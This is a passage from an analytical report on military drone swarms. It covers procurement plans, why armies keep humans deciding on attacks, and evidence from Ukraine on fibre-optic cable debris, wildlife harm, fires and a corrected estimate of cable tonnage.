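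The third reason is a shortage of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because Russia has many more soldiers. Tollast estimates that the British Army has several hundred trained drone operators, probably less than half a percent of the force, and that Ukraine trained only 5,000 last year. He adds that such figures understate the labour involved, since each operator depends on drivers, engineers, bomb assemblers and specialists in communications and electronic warfare. Even if software lets one pilot fly ten drones, people still have to prepare the bombs and drive the drones to the launch site.

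### Why armies still want people to decide

Officers have practical reasons, apart from law and ethics, to keep people involved in the decision to attack. Software that attacks the wrong vehicle wastes a weapon and may kill the army's own soldiers. An enemy who learns how the software identifies targets can also build decoys, and if the software ranks targets by value, it will send drones to the decoy that looks most valuable. A person might be fooled too, but usually knows more about the battle than a camera can show, such as where friendly troops have moved in the last hour.

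Nobody can call back a drone that picks the wrong target while out of contact. Armies also need to know what an attack achieved, and Tollast expects that someone will still have to assess the damage, ideally from high-definition video. If Swarmer's software wrongly classifies a destroyed bunker as intact, the bombers may waste more bombs on it.

At Fort Bragg in August 2026, the US Army tested drone swarms, autonomous trucks, robots for clearing obstacles, and an anti-drone gun turret that needed a person's authorisation to fire. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, takes the turret as a sign that human decisions remain central to the Army's approach. It is some evidence of that, particularly because speed matters in defence against drones. But this was one experiment, and a commander facing a hundred incoming drones might switch to automatic fire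 if the turret allowed it.

### What armed forces plan to buy

The Pentagon is buying small drones much faster than it is publishing evidence on how people will control them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that it plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of a competition in Colorado, after ordering about 30,000 earlier in the year. Its goal is more than 200,000 by 2027. So far, the programme has mostly involved cheap one-way attack drones. The drones are improving quickly. All eleven models in the latest long-distance test flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first competition reached 10 kilometres. Auterion's American branch took part but did not make the leaderboard for long-range strikes, although the contest may have tested different qualities from the Florida demonstration.

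These orders are for drones, not swarms. The software that could turn them into coordinated groups comes from separate programmes. One is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which the Pentagon launched on 13 January 2026 and which is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). An official said it "places the operator at the center" and reduces workload. The announcement doesn't include any measurements or say how many vehicles each operator would direct, but the Pentagon has promised to publish the results when the competition ends. Those results could fill part of the gap in field data since OFFSET if they cover operators' mistakes as well as their workload.

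Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also wants a single command for such weapons, and proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable from a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained. The Pentagon intends to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass a law in time. The command's mission statement includes the phrases "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention human control. The omission alone proves little, because the rules on human judgement are in separate national policies.

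Britain has been less specific, promising in its Defence Investment Plan to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that a group of companies showed its swarming work to the defence ministry on 28 April 2026. Tollast thinks British officials hesitate to buy drones because they expect the drones to become obsolete. He thinks this is less of a problem than it was, because new software can keep older drones useful for years.

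Jennings reports in *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister* that, according to the minister, Pål Jonson, a Saab system would let one soldier control up to 100 small drones. Tollast also writes that one person can control 100 drones today. The OFFSET trials make this number believable for searching a town, but not for attacks that each need a person's approval.

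Russia's plans are larger still. A draft strategy covering civilian and military aviation sets targets of around 130,000 uncrewed aircraft by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, according to CSIS. Russia may miss these targets, particularly as more than half of the AI-related parts recovered from its drones came from US-based companies. But its factories already make thousands of Shahed-type drones a month, which gives a first idea of how many wrecks a long war could leave on the ground.

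## Field observation of drone debris and wildlife in Ukraine

Most field evidence on how drones affect the environment comes from Ukraine. Two armies have used huge numbers of expendable drones there for years, along a front of about 1,200 kilometres that crosses farmland, forest and nature reserves. Nearly all of this evidence concerns drones that do not form swarms, either small attack drones that pilots fly one at a time or Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones.

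The observations vary in quality. Many rest on photographs or video, others only on accounts from soldiers and other witnesses, and very few on surveys by scientists.

| Observation | Photographed or filmed | Reported by witnesses | Surveyed by scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable over trees and fields | Yes | Yes, by soldiers on both sides | No |
| Nests containing cable | Yes | Yes, by soldiers | Not yet, but a museum holds two |
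| Birds trapped in cable | Yes | Yes, by soldiers and a bird refuge | No |
| Cable around deer antlers | Unclear | Second-hand | No |
| Livestock eating cable | Unclear | Second-hand | No |
| Snagged people and vehicles | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wrecks and unexploded drones | Yes | Yes, by foresters and investigators | No |
| Fires from crashed drones | Yes | Yes, by fire and forest services | Only for the war as a whole |
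| Disturbed animals | No | Yes, by a soldier | Only for the war as a whole |

### How a fibre-optic drone leaves its cable behind

A fibre-optic drone carries a factory-wound spool of cable on its underside or rear. The cable, at most about a quarter of a millimetre thick, unwinds as the drone flies. It carries the pilot's commands to the drone and live video back, and radio jamming cannot interrupt either. Because the spool travels with the drone, the drone lays the cable down instead of dragging it. Braszko (2025) writes in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a guide for American soldiers, that fast drones can therefore cross even forests without tangling, although a drone that circles an object may snap its line.

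Leon Moreland, a researcher at the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British organisation, says spools usually hold 5 to 20 kilometres of cable and the longest reported held 41. Spools have since grown. Serhii Lavrentiev, a Ukrainian drone operator quoted by Gwara Media (2026), said that Russian forces in the Kharkiv region used 20- or 30-kilometre spools in 2025 and now use 50-kilometre ones. A flight can leave behind no more cable than its spool holds. A drone that hits a target 8 kilometres away stretches at least 8 kilometres of cable across the land, and the rest stays on the wrecked spool. Ten such flights from one position leave at least 80 kilometres of cable on the land.

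Braszko says no device yet exists for reeling the cable back in. People would have to gather it by hand, on ground that is often mined and constantly watched by enemy drones. In Meduza's *Fiber-optic cables used to guide drones are blanketing Ukraine’s front line*, the ecologist Oleksii Vasyliuk calls the cable a "paradoxical pollutant". He thinks it could be the one legacy of the war that people can remove fairly quickly, but only if the fighting stops before the cable crumbles.

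### Cable in forests and fields

In June 2025, soldiers of Ukraine's 63rd Brigade filmed strands of cable hanging from the treetops of Serebryansky Forest, on the border between the Luhansk and Donetsk regions. They said cable covered dozens of square kilometres almost entirely. Russian soldiers described the same forest as a jungle with cables in place of vines. The agreement between opposing sides makes these accounts more credible, but nobody has measured the area or the amount of cable in it.

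Press photographers have recorded cable elsewhere. The Kyiv Independent published a picture of threads in Pokrovsk dated 8 April 2025, and Meduza has one of cable on trees in Druzhkivka a year later. These pictures show that cable is present and sometimes dense, but they are a poor guide to the average because photographers have no reason to publish pictures of fields without it. *Fiber-optic web* (Pavlyi, 2026), an article for the Ukraine War Environmental Consequences Work Group (UWEC), says the State Emergency Service reported finding no cable in the areas of the Donetsk region that its bomb-disposal teams had surveyed. This is most likely because the teams work away from the heaviest fighting.

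Cable also entangles people and machines. Ukrainian soldiers have demonstrated on camera how easily a person gets tangled, and Moreland found pictures on social media of tyres and axles wrapped in cable. A Russian regional politician, Vladislav Atmakhov, said in spring 2025 that the build-up of cable was already hindering vehicles. Moreland expects similar trouble for tractors, fire engines and the flails that beat the ground to set off mines. UWEC Work Group's *Fiber-optic drone waste in Ukraine* (2026) reports no confirmed interference with mine clearance so far, but this is weak evidence of safety if clearance teams have yet to work in places with much cable.

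### Nests and trapped animals

Yuriy Kokhan, an engineer in Ukraine's Azov Brigade, found a nest lined with cable on 2 June 2025 while clearing a path through woodland north of Toretsk. The nest lay on the ground, and he thought an explosion might have blown it out of a tree. He photographed it in his palm and left it in the woodland. A Russian TikTok account later cropped out the Ukrainian insignia on Kokhan's glove and credited the find to a Russian soldier (Palmer 2026, *Birds in Ukraine are building nests from drone cable*), so one nest could be mistaken for two.

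Stronger evidence came a year later, when a museum in Kyiv obtained an actual nest. A border guard, Mykhailo Mlechko, had found it near the village of Chorne in the Kharkiv region, according to the War Museum's *A Bird's Nest Made of Fibre Optic Cable* (2026). By late June the museum had two nests. It plans to lend one to researchers in the Netherlands, where the biologist Auke-Florian Hiemstra will look for traces of DNA to identify the species that built it. Another photograph, by the researcher Oleh Malchenko, shows a nest that rolled out of a tree in the Donbas after a glide bomb knocked it down, according to TechSpot (2026). There are at least three separate nests, or four if the museum's second nest is not the one Malchenko photographed. Soldiers in three regions told Reuters they had found others.

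The nests show that birds collect the cable, but not that it harms them. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Bird Nests of Fiber-Optic Cables Show War’s Impact on Ukraine* (2026), Hiemstra suggests that the cable could entangle birds or make their nests stronger. Birds have used war debris before. Britain's Natural History Museum has a nest from the Boer War, lined with horsehair and with cloth that probably came from bandages.

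Trapped birds are better evidence of harm. In January 2026, Ukrainian drone operators found an owl hanging between two trees near Lyman, its legs and wings caught in cable, and filmed themselves cutting it free. Soldiers had rescued a sparrowhawk in November 2025. Vasyliuk says owls make up the "overwhelming majority" of documented cases of dead or injured birds, but gives no number. Owls may be especially vulnerable because many hunt among trees in the dark. Soldiers are also more likely to notice and film a dangling owl than a bat or a mouse, so the known cases may not show accurately which animals suffer most.

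A refuge near Kyiv has taken in dozens of birds wounded in the war. Its director, Iryna Snopko, told the French news agency AFP, in a report carried by Modern Ghana, that birds "very often" injure their wings in fibre-optic cables and anti-drone nets. She did not say how many injuries each caused. Soldiers hang the nets over roads and trenches. Ihor Shvachuk, a soldier in the Kherson region, said he freed six birds from nets within several days, including a European roller, a magpie, a starling and a thrush. Armies might hang the same nets against swarms, so birds could be caught in them however the attacker steers the drones.

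Evidence on mammals is thinner. Maxim Soroka, a Ukrainian expert on environmental safety, told Pavlyi that cable had been found wrapped around deer antlers, but gave no place or date. In *Systematic Framework for Rapid Assessment of Emerging Technological Contamination* (2026), Lyudmyla and Oleksii Antypenko write that field evidence "confirms" that livestock have swallowed cable. They took this claim from a website, as the war prevented them from doing fieldwork.

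The two organisations that have followed the subject most closely both acknowledge that they have little evidence. Moreland wrote that examples of affected wildlife had been "hard to find", and he relied on a comparison with lost fishing gear, which can strangle animals or cut off limbs. Pavlyi reported in February 2026 that research was "only just beginning". Soroka thinks a wolf, deer or hare could bite through or pull free of a few strands but might die of exhaustion in a dense tangle. This is plausible, but no one has reported how often it happens.

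### Wrecks, batteries and unexploded charges

Every attack drone that reaches the ground leaves a wreck, whether or not it hits its target. Alexander Vinyukov, who directs an agricultural research station in the Donetsk region, told Pavlyi that he worries more about lithium batteries than about cable. Drones also contain copper, cobalt, manganese and nickel. His concern is reasonable, but it is based on the drones' materials, not on soil samples from around wrecks. Eugene Simonov, another UWEC ecologist, says researchers have not yet determined how much toxic material each model contains.

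Some wrecks still contain explosives. Ukrainian investigators have recovered unexploded drones, including some of the type they linked to the Zaporizhzhia deaths. The Antypenkos cite a Ukrainian drone trainer who said that even skilled pilots succeed on only 40 to 50% of fibre-optic missions, because of tangled lines, wind, and shellfire that cuts the cable. Many drones therefore come down away from their targets. Some explode when they crash, so the trainer's figure does not show how many still have a live charge. Pilots also land drones beside roads to ambush vehicles, and if the cable breaks during the wait, an armed drone may be left in the grass.

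Russian forces also use drones to drop small "petal" mines, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Wildfire has consumed vast chunks of Ukraine* (2025). In the article, Serhii Skoryk, the director of Kamianska Sich national park in the Kherson region, said his staff once cleared eight hectares near a road and found petal mines there again a few days later.

### Fires

Fires are the best-documented damage from drones because fire crews and foresters record where and when each one starts. On 7 May 2026, two Shahed-type drones crashed in the exclusion zone around the Chornobyl nuclear plant during an attack on the Kyiv region. The State Emergency Service blamed them for a forest fire that had spread to about 1,100 hectares by the next day, according to United24 Media's *Russian Shahed Drone Crash Ignites Massive Fire in Chornobyl Zone* (2026). By the morning of 9 May, the fire had reached about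 1,200 hectares. The Watchers (2026), citing statements from the nature reserve, reported that landmines, strong wind and dry air slowed the crews.

Another Shahed started a fire in the Zhytomyr region that burned only 100 square metres. Foresters found pieces of its engine at the site, which is firm evidence of the cause. In UNN's *Forest fire breaks out in Zhytomyr region due to Russian drone debris*, the state forestry company says the fire stayed small because the weather was calm and five forest guards responded quickly with a fire engine and a tractor.

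The two cases suggest that the damage depends less on the drone than on the weather and on whether anyone can reach the fire. A third case, in the Kherson region, supports this. Debris from a drone the Ukrainians shot down set fire to a forest floor. Mines kept the foresters from the source, and Russian drones then attacked the crews and forced them to stop work. *Russian FPV drones attacked firefighters whilst they were extinguishing forest fire* reports that the fire spread to 27 hectares of pine in the meantime. Skoryk says a drone approaches his park's fire engine about half the time his staff are fighting a fire. They first tried jammers, which did not work on the newest drones, and now post two people with hunting rifles to guard the others.

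The Kherson fire also shows that shooting down a drone does not prevent environmental damage, but only changes where the wreck lands. A defender facing a large swarm would have to shoot down many more drones, over forest as well as bare ground.

These accounts come from Ukrainian state bodies, which have an interest in blaming Russia and may later use the records to claim reparations. But these bodies do not attribute all damage to drones. DPA's *Ukrainian foresters battle wildfire sparked by shelling near border* (2026) reported that, on the same day as the Chornobyl crash, Ukraine's forestry agency attributed a larger, 2,400-hectare fire on the Russian border to shelling.

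### Disturbance from flights

Biologists have often studied how animals, especially birds, react to small research drones. *Drones and war* (2026) notes that the environmental effects of military drones have had little attention by comparison. Evidence from the front is mostly anecdotal. Vyacheslav Kaistro, a soldier and birdwatcher, told AFP that he saw "traumatised" animals that behaved as though drugged. He lost a leg to a mine in 2023, so he probably saw the animals before fibre-optic drones came into use, and shellfire could easily explain their behaviour.

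Scientists have measured disturbance from the war as a whole. Russell, Franco and colleagues (2024), in *Active European warzone impacts raptor migration*, followed 19 greater spotted eagles that already carried GPS tags when they crossed Ukraine in spring 2022. The eagles flew an average of 85 kilometres farther than usual, according to *Has the war forced eagles to alter their migration routes in Ukraine?* (Hubareva and Viter, 2024). A second study compared mammals in the Chornobyl exclusion zone before, during and after the Russian occupation of 2022. The Doñana Biological Station's *The war in Ukraine alters the behavior of wildlife in Chernobyl* (2026) reports that several species immediately changed their activity patterns, to a degree that varied with the species and the intensity of the disturbance. Both studies include data from before the invasion, which the reports of cable and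 nests lack. But both concern the first months of the war, when drones were much rarer, and neither separates the effects of drones from those of troops, vehicles and artillery.

### Separating drone damage from the rest of the war

Other weapons had already damaged most of the places where drones have done damage. Serebryansky Forest had been under heavy shelling for two years before fibre-optic drones arrived, so a biologist who found few birds there now could not conclude that the cable was the cause. In *Wings of war*, Węgrzyn, Leniowski and colleagues (2025) used open sources to trace bird losses in Ukraine and found that loyalty to breeding grounds and migration routes may keep birds returning to places that fighting has made dangerous. These birds face cable, nets, explosions and burnt nesting sites at once.

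The causes of fires are just as hard to separate. Nearly a million hectares of Ukraine burned in 2024, and about a third of that was abandoned farmland turning into grass or young forest, which burns easily. The year was also hot and dry. A drone may start a fire, but mines then keep firefighters away and can explode in the heat, spreading the fire further. In that case, attributing the whole burnt area to the drone makes little sense.

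Satellites can show where land burned but seldom what started the fire. *Attribution of landscape fires to warfare vs peacetime drivers* (Kryshtop and Krakovska, 2026) uses location and weather to estimate, without site visits, what share of fires would not have happened in peacetime. *Spatial quantification of the impact of the Russo–Ukrainian War on landscape fires* (Zibtsev, Vasylyshyn and colleagues, 2026) found that the pattern of fires followed the location and intensity of the fighting. These methods can attribute fires to the war, but a fire started by a drone strike looks much like one started by a shell in the same dry field when seen from space.

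Visiting the sites is seldom possible. The Kyiv Independent reported that even away from the front, the ornithologist Nataliia Atamas spent months seeking an exemption from wartime sailing limits to resume her long-running bird surveys by boat on the Dnipro, without success. Russia now holds Serebryansky Forest and has declared UWEC an "undesirable organisation", so the group's ecologists are unlikely to work there. Soldiers are best placed to observe, and a few have the training. Volodymyr Novak, a biologist who serves in electronic warfare, told Palmer that the effects of cable on birds would become clear only in a few years, since 2025 was practically the first nesting season with widespread fibre-optic drones.

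### What a field survey would measure

The Antypenkos propose starting within a year of gaining access, by measuring how much cable lies in different places and testing samples of it. The cable's material is uncertain, since Palmer describes a glass core and Moreland expects plastic, but a laboratory could identify it from a short length. Researchers would have to choose the survey plots at random, including places where nobody has reported cable, or the results would repeat the bias of the photographs.

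To isolate the effect of cable, biologists could compare patches of forest that had similar shelling and burning but different amounts of cable, searching each for trapped and dead animals. They would need to record how long they searched and how quickly scavengers remove carcasses, because foxes may take many of the dead animals before biologists can count them. They could also compare how many chicks survive in nests with and without cable. Comparing soil from beside drone wrecks, from shell craters and from undisturbed ground nearby would help show how much metal the drones had added.

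The best test would be to clear the cable from some patches, leave it in others for a season or two, and compare how wildlife fares. The Antypenkos allow one to four years for studying wildlife and estimate the cost at €300,000 to €700,000. Leaving cable in place for that long would conflict with Vasyliuk's advice to collect it before it breaks up, so the uncleared patches would have to be small.

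## Estimates and indirect studies of environmental damage

*Systematic Framework for Rapid Assessment of Emerging Technological Contamination*, the Antypenkos' preprint of January 2026, gives the first estimate of how much drone cable lies in Ukraine. They calculate that both sides left a total of 13,080 tonnes in 2024 and 2025, with a range of about 8,500 to 17,700 tonnes. The estimate covers drones that pilots flew one at a time, not swarms. It is probably about ten times too high or more, because the Antypenkos used the wrong weight for the cable.

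### How the Antypenkos reached 13,080 tonnes

They multiplied the number of fibre-optic drones by 10 kilometres of cable each, and the resulting length by 1.2 grams per metre.

| | Drones of all kinds | Share with cable | Drones with cable | Cable (km) | Weight (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2024 | 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 | 500,000 | 600 |
| Ukraine, 2025 | 4,000,000 | 6% | 240,000 | 2,400,000 | 2,880 |
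| Russia, 2024 | – | – | 200,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,400 |
| Russia, 2025 | – | – | 600,000 | 6,000,000 | 7,200 |
| Total | | | 1,090,000 | 10,900,000 | 13,080 |

The production figures are rough. Ukraine's 4 million was the yearly capacity its factories had reached by November 2025, so they may have built fewer drones that year. The Russian figure is based on a report by the state news agency TASS that monthly output of one model, the Prince Vandal, had passed 50,000 by September 2025. The Antypenkos multiplied this by twelve, although output had reportedly grown tenfold during the year. If it rose steadily from 5,000 in January to 50,000 in September and then stayed there, the year's total would be about 400,000 drones instead of 600,000. Their figure of 200,000 for 2024 also looks high, because Meduza dates Russia's mass use of these drones to the autumn of that year.

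Other choices make the estimate too low. The Antypenkos left out every Russian model except the Prince Vandal, and for Ukraine they used a smaller share of fibre-optic drones than the 10% that Moreland mentions. Ten kilometres of cable is also short for 2025, when many spools held 20 km or more. Any cable left on a wrecked spool is still waste.

### A mistake in the weight

At 1.2 grams per metre, 10 kilometres of cable would weigh 12 kilograms. The Antypenkos wrongly call their per-metre figure consistent with a Russian spool that weighs 1 kilogram. The figure is also inconsistent with their own description of the cable. A solid strand 0.25 millimetres thick, made of the plastic they assume at the density they give, would weigh about 0.058 grams per metre.

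Manufacturers' figures are close to that. L3Harris' *Drone Fiber-Optic Tether (DFT)* (2026), a sales sheet from an American defence company, lists the weight of each cable pack before and after the cable has unspooled. The 10-kilometre pack drops from 850 grams to 165, so its cable weighs 685 grams. Across the five packs, which hold 2 to 25 kilometres, the cable weighs 53 to 69 grams per kilometre. A retailer's page, RCDrone's *RJXHOBBY 3-30KM Fiber-Optic Data Link Module Spool*, gives 65 grams per kilometre. GetFPV's *Fiber Optic Canister* lists a full 10-kilometre canister at 950 grams.

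At these weights, the Antypenkos' 10.9 million kilometres of cable weigh about 580 to 750 tonnes. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time while keeping the others as published, except in the last row, which changes two.

| Change to the calculation | Total for 2024 and 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| None | 13,080 |
| Russian output in 2025 rises gradually | 10,650 |
| 10% of Ukrainian drones have cable in both years | 15,600 |
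| Each drone carries 7 to 13 km of cable | 9,160–17,000 |
| Cable weighs 53 to 69 g per km | 580–750 |
| Cable weighs 53 to 69 g per km and each drone carries 20 km | 1,160–1,490 |

The Antypenkos considered only weights between 0.7 and 1.7 grams per metre, so their 35% margin of error excludes the likely answer.

The Antypenkos also compared their total with two outside estimates. One puts the cable at 2,900 kilometres for every kilometre of front, or about 3.5 million kilometres along the whole line. The other puts Russia's needs at about 6 million kilometres a year, exactly the length they had calculated for 2025. Both are estimates of length, which they converted into 4,176 and 7,200 tonnes using the same 1.2 grams per metre as in their own calculation, so the comparison could not reveal an error in that figure. The exact match on Russia's cable may mean that both calculations began from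 similar round numbers.

Trade figures suggest that the length could be too low. Russia bought nearly 60 million kilometres of optical fibre in 2025, according to an analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia Forced to Rely on Chinese Optical Fiber Imports* (2026). This includes fibre for telephone and internet networks, but Russia's share of world consumption had jumped from under 1% to 10.5%, and ordinary networks seldom grow that fast. *Russia faces fibre optic shortage as supplies run out* (Levytska, 2026) gives a much lower figure of at least 15 to 20 million kilometres a year, also for all uses. China sent Russia about 528,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable in August 2025, according to customs data reported by Euromaidan Press. One cable can contain many fibres, so this figure may be consistent with the 60 million kilometres of fibre.

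Even if Russia had used all 60 million kilometres of fibre on drones, that fibre would have weighed about 3,900 tonnes, little more than half of what the Antypenkos attribute to Russia for that year. A more reasonable total for both countries over the two years is several hundred to about 1,500 tonnes, although it could be higher if Russia used a large part of its imports on drones.

A lower weight would not reduce the length of cable on the ground or the danger to an animal that flies into a strand. Spread evenly over the 40,000 to 65,000 square kilometres that the Antypenkos count as the operational area, 10.9 million kilometres of cable would come to about 170 to 270 kilometres per square kilometre. They give 204 to 327, which seems to be the number of kilograms per square kilometre instead.

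The weight matters more for estimating the cost of cleanup. The Antypenkos budget €300 to €800 per tonne for collecting and transporting the cable. At 65 grams per kilometre, a tonne of cable is more than 15,000 kilometres long, so this comes to 2 to 5 cents per kilometre, which is too little to pay for removing cable from mined woodland. The true cost will depend on how long the cable is and how dangerous the ground is.

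### Glass or plastic?

The Antypenkos assume that the cable is polymethyl methacrylate (PMMA), or acrylic glass, thinly coated in a fluorine-based plastic. They did not test any cable, and neither did Moreland, on whom they largely rely. In May 2025 he reasoned that plastic fibre was "more suitable for drone use" because it is lighter, more flexible and less brittle than glass. This inference was then presented as a finding. The preprint's abstract says that analysis "confirms" PMMA, and Orlov and Sakun (2026), two engineers in Kharkiv who propose a robot for collecting the cable, write that plastic fibre is the type most often used in the field.

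The fibre trade describes a different material, a standard type of glass fibre called G.657.A2 that keeps its signal when wound tightly. Patidar, an analyst at the market research firm CRU, attributes rising Chinese demand for this fibre to drones and data centres. DroneXL (2026) and RCDrone both name it for spools of 10 to 30 kilometres. The American Ceramic Society reports that some manufacturers have switched production from ordinary telecom fibre to the G.657.A family, which they sell for data centres and drones.

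The loss of light along the fibre also suggests that it is glass. Every 10 decibels of loss cuts the light to a tenth. L3Harris's 25-kilometre pack loses 8 decibels, so about 16% of the light reaches the far end. Ordinary plastic (PMMA) fibre loses something like 100 decibels per kilometre, which leaves one ten-billionth of the light after the first kilometre, so it could not carry a video link over 10 kilometres.

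The cable is therefore almost certainly glass with a plastic coating, at least on the long spools that make up most of the waste.

### What glass changes

Moreland writes that the cables could persist for more than 600 years "due to their composition", but does not show how he reached that number. The Antypenkos give 400 to 1,200 years for PMMA. Neither figure applies to the glass, which is silica, the main ingredient of most sand. It may last far longer than 600 years, but it is chemically inert. The coating will break down first, and nobody has measured how long that takes in a Ukrainian field.

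Broken glass fibre poses a different hazard from crumbling plastic. Eugene Simonov, the UWEC ecologist, told Meduza that the cable will most likely break into sharp fragments that can cause injury. Orlov and Sakun note that the cable withstands a strong pull but breaks when bent sharply, and that short pieces are harder to collect. Vasyliuk's advice to gather the cable before it crumbles applies equally to glass fibre, but people collecting it would need gloves and eye protection.

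Some of the cable is also glass rather than plastic. The glass strand in a standard telecom fibre is 0.125 millimetres thick and weighs about 27 grams per kilometre. If the whole cable weighs 65 grams per kilometre, the coating makes up the other 38. The Antypenkos' 10.9 million kilometres would then contain roughly 300 tonnes of glass and 400 tonnes of plastic. The spool housings, which they don't count, would add up to 180 tonnes, based on L3Harris's weight for a 10-kilometre pack.

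The Antypenkos give contradictory estimates of microplastic (plastic particles smaller than about 5 millimetres). In the abstract they estimate 130 tonnes a year, or 1% of the total weight, and Meduza repeated that number. In the results section the Ukrainian and Russian figures add up to 0.26 tonnes a year, about 500 times less. The 1% is a general assumption about plastics, and the Antypenkos acknowledge that nobody has measured the rate for this cable. One percent of 400 tonnes of coating would be about 4 tonnes a year.

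The claim about PFAS changes most. PFAS are a large class of fluorine-based chemicals that break down extremely slowly, some of them toxic. The Antypenkos calculate that the cable contains 523 tonnes of PFAS plastic, or 4% of its weight. In a plastic fibre, the fluorine-based layer keeps the light inside the core. In telecom glass fibre, a second layer of glass does this, so the cable doesn't need fluorine-based plastic there, though the outer coating could still contain some. Maksym Soroka, the environmental safety expert, calls the coating's composition the "key question" in 112.ua's *Fiber Optic Debris from Drones Poses a Growing Threat to Ecosystems*. L3Harris does not state what its coating is made of.

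Even if the cable were plastic, correcting the weight would reduce the estimated PFAS to about 25 to 45 tonnes. For comparison, the Antypenkos cite annual use of 45,000 to 80,000 tonnes in textiles and related industries in the European Union. They also point out that living things absorb little of these plastics while the molecules remain large, although slow decay might release smaller, more harmful ones. There is currently no good evidence that drone cable is an important source of PFAS.

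### Evidence from soil, fishing gear and civilian drones

Because scientists have not surveyed the front, ecologists draw on studies of other kinds of pollution. The soil studies are the most developed. Pavlyi cites German research that found microplastics can affect soil much as drought does, and another study that linked them to damaged soil microbes, lower crop yields and higher emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The Antypenkos cite experiments in which earthworms exposed to microplastics grew, bred and burrowed less.

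These effects could occur beneath a dense tangle of decaying cable, but the average amount of plastic in the soil would be tiny. If all 400 tonnes of coating crumbled into the top 10 centimetres of soil across the operational area, each kilogram of soil would contain less than 0.1 milligrams of plastic. An experiment that mixed in 0.1% plastic by weight would use more than ten thousand times as much. Cable lies very unevenly, so some places would have far more, but the results of such an experiment could not be applied to whole fields. Moreland cites studies of PMMA particles for harm to crops and marine algae, but these are of little use if the cable is glass.

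Ukrainian experts disagree about how plastic from the cables could affect farming. Vinyukov, the agricultural researcher from Donetsk, expects little effect on crops because plants take up nutrients through their roots and do not use plastic. Soroka also expects little effect, particularly on produce that grows above ground. Both focus on whether plastic enters the plant, but a crop could still suffer if the soil held less water or had fewer worms. Vasyliuk describes a more direct route for contamination, in which a harvester mixes cable dust into the wheat or corn.

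Moreland's comparison of fibre-optic cable with lost fishing gear is useful for identifying the danger but not for estimating deaths. Both are thin, strong and hard to see. However, a net has a mesh made to hold animals, and it can drift and catch more of them for years, whereas cable mostly stays where it fell. Glass fibre may also snap when a struggling animal kinks it, which nylon line usually won't. Soldiers have cut owls free from the cable, though, so it doesn't always snap. The comparison would fit better at sea. In February 2026 Russia tested an uncrewed boat called Skorlupa, which trails a fibre-optic line that sinks, according to Meduza.

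Research on how animals react to civilian drones is even less applicable to military swarms. Scientists who photograph a bird colony normally fly one drone and try to keep it far enough away not to disturb the birds. An attack drone flies low and may explode at the end of its flight, and others may follow minutes later. Birds that tolerate a research drone may still abandon their nests under repeated attacks. A swarm differs from both kinds of flight because many drones arrive together and may circle an area for as long as their batteries last. Armies could measure the response at a training range by counting birds before, during and after a flight of unarmed drones.

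### Batteries, explosives and what the drones hit

Estimating the damage from batteries requires knowing their weight, the share whose casings split or burn, and the amount of metal that then reaches soil or water. Vinyukov and Simonov give none of these numbers. Trade data only roughly indicate the scale. According to Euromaidan Press, China's exports of lithium-ion batteries to Russia reached $54 million in June 2025, compared with $11 to $12 million a month to Ukraine. Drones probably use many of these batteries, but their weight cannot be calculated from their price unless the battery type is known, and nobody knows how many ended up on the battlefield.

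Explosives are better understood. Weir and Minor found very little research on armed drones and the environment in 2017, but they noted that the missiles and bombs carried by large drones contain TNT and RDX. Both are toxic and can spread from soil into groundwater. Most research on their residues comes from military training ranges, where explosives land on the same ground for years. A small attack drone carries a much smaller charge, so one crash would add little, but residues might build up in a similar way along a trench line that drones hit every day.

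Drones can also cause pollution through what they destroy, a risk that Weir and Minor think needs more research. In an attack reported in Ukraine in 2017, a small drone blew up an ammunition dump with grenades, which probably polluted a large area. Attacks on fuel depots, chemical plants and waterworks carry similar risks. Weir and Minor think better surveillance could conceivably encourage armies to attack such places, but they had no data to test this. A swarm could make it easier to attack many of them at once, and a tally of batteries and cable would not include the resulting pollution.

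### Production and energy

There appears to be no traceable figure for the emissions from making one attack drone, so nobody can yet say whether drones cause more or fewer emissions than the shells and aircraft they replace. Moreland writes that manufacturing accounts for a significant part of the cable's environmental impact, but he gives no amount and is referring to plastic fibre.

A fair comparison would count the emissions for each target destroyed. By the Ukrainian trainer's figures, even skilled pilots succeed on half of their fibre-optic missions at best, so each hit takes at least two drones on average. An analyst would have to add up the emissions from making, charging and transporting these drones, then do the same for the shells or flights needed to achieve the same result. The answer might differ between targets, because a drone could easily save fuel if it replaces a long flight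 by a crewed jet but might not if it replaces a few shells.

Developing the software for autonomous drones also uses energy. *The Environmental Impact of Military AI* (Teeratanabodee, 2022) argues that armed forces overlook this energy use, along with the mining of nickel, cobalt and graphite for electronics. It cites a forecast that computing of all kinds could use up to 8% of the world's energy by 2030, but gives no figure for any weapon. Developers can train a recognition model once and copy it onto every drone, so the training energy per drone falls as production grows. For drones built in the hundreds of thousands, the batteries and electronics may well do more environmental damage than the software. Frequent retraining, which Scaleout plans for its software, would increase the software's share of the damage.

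### A thousand drones with cable and a thousand without

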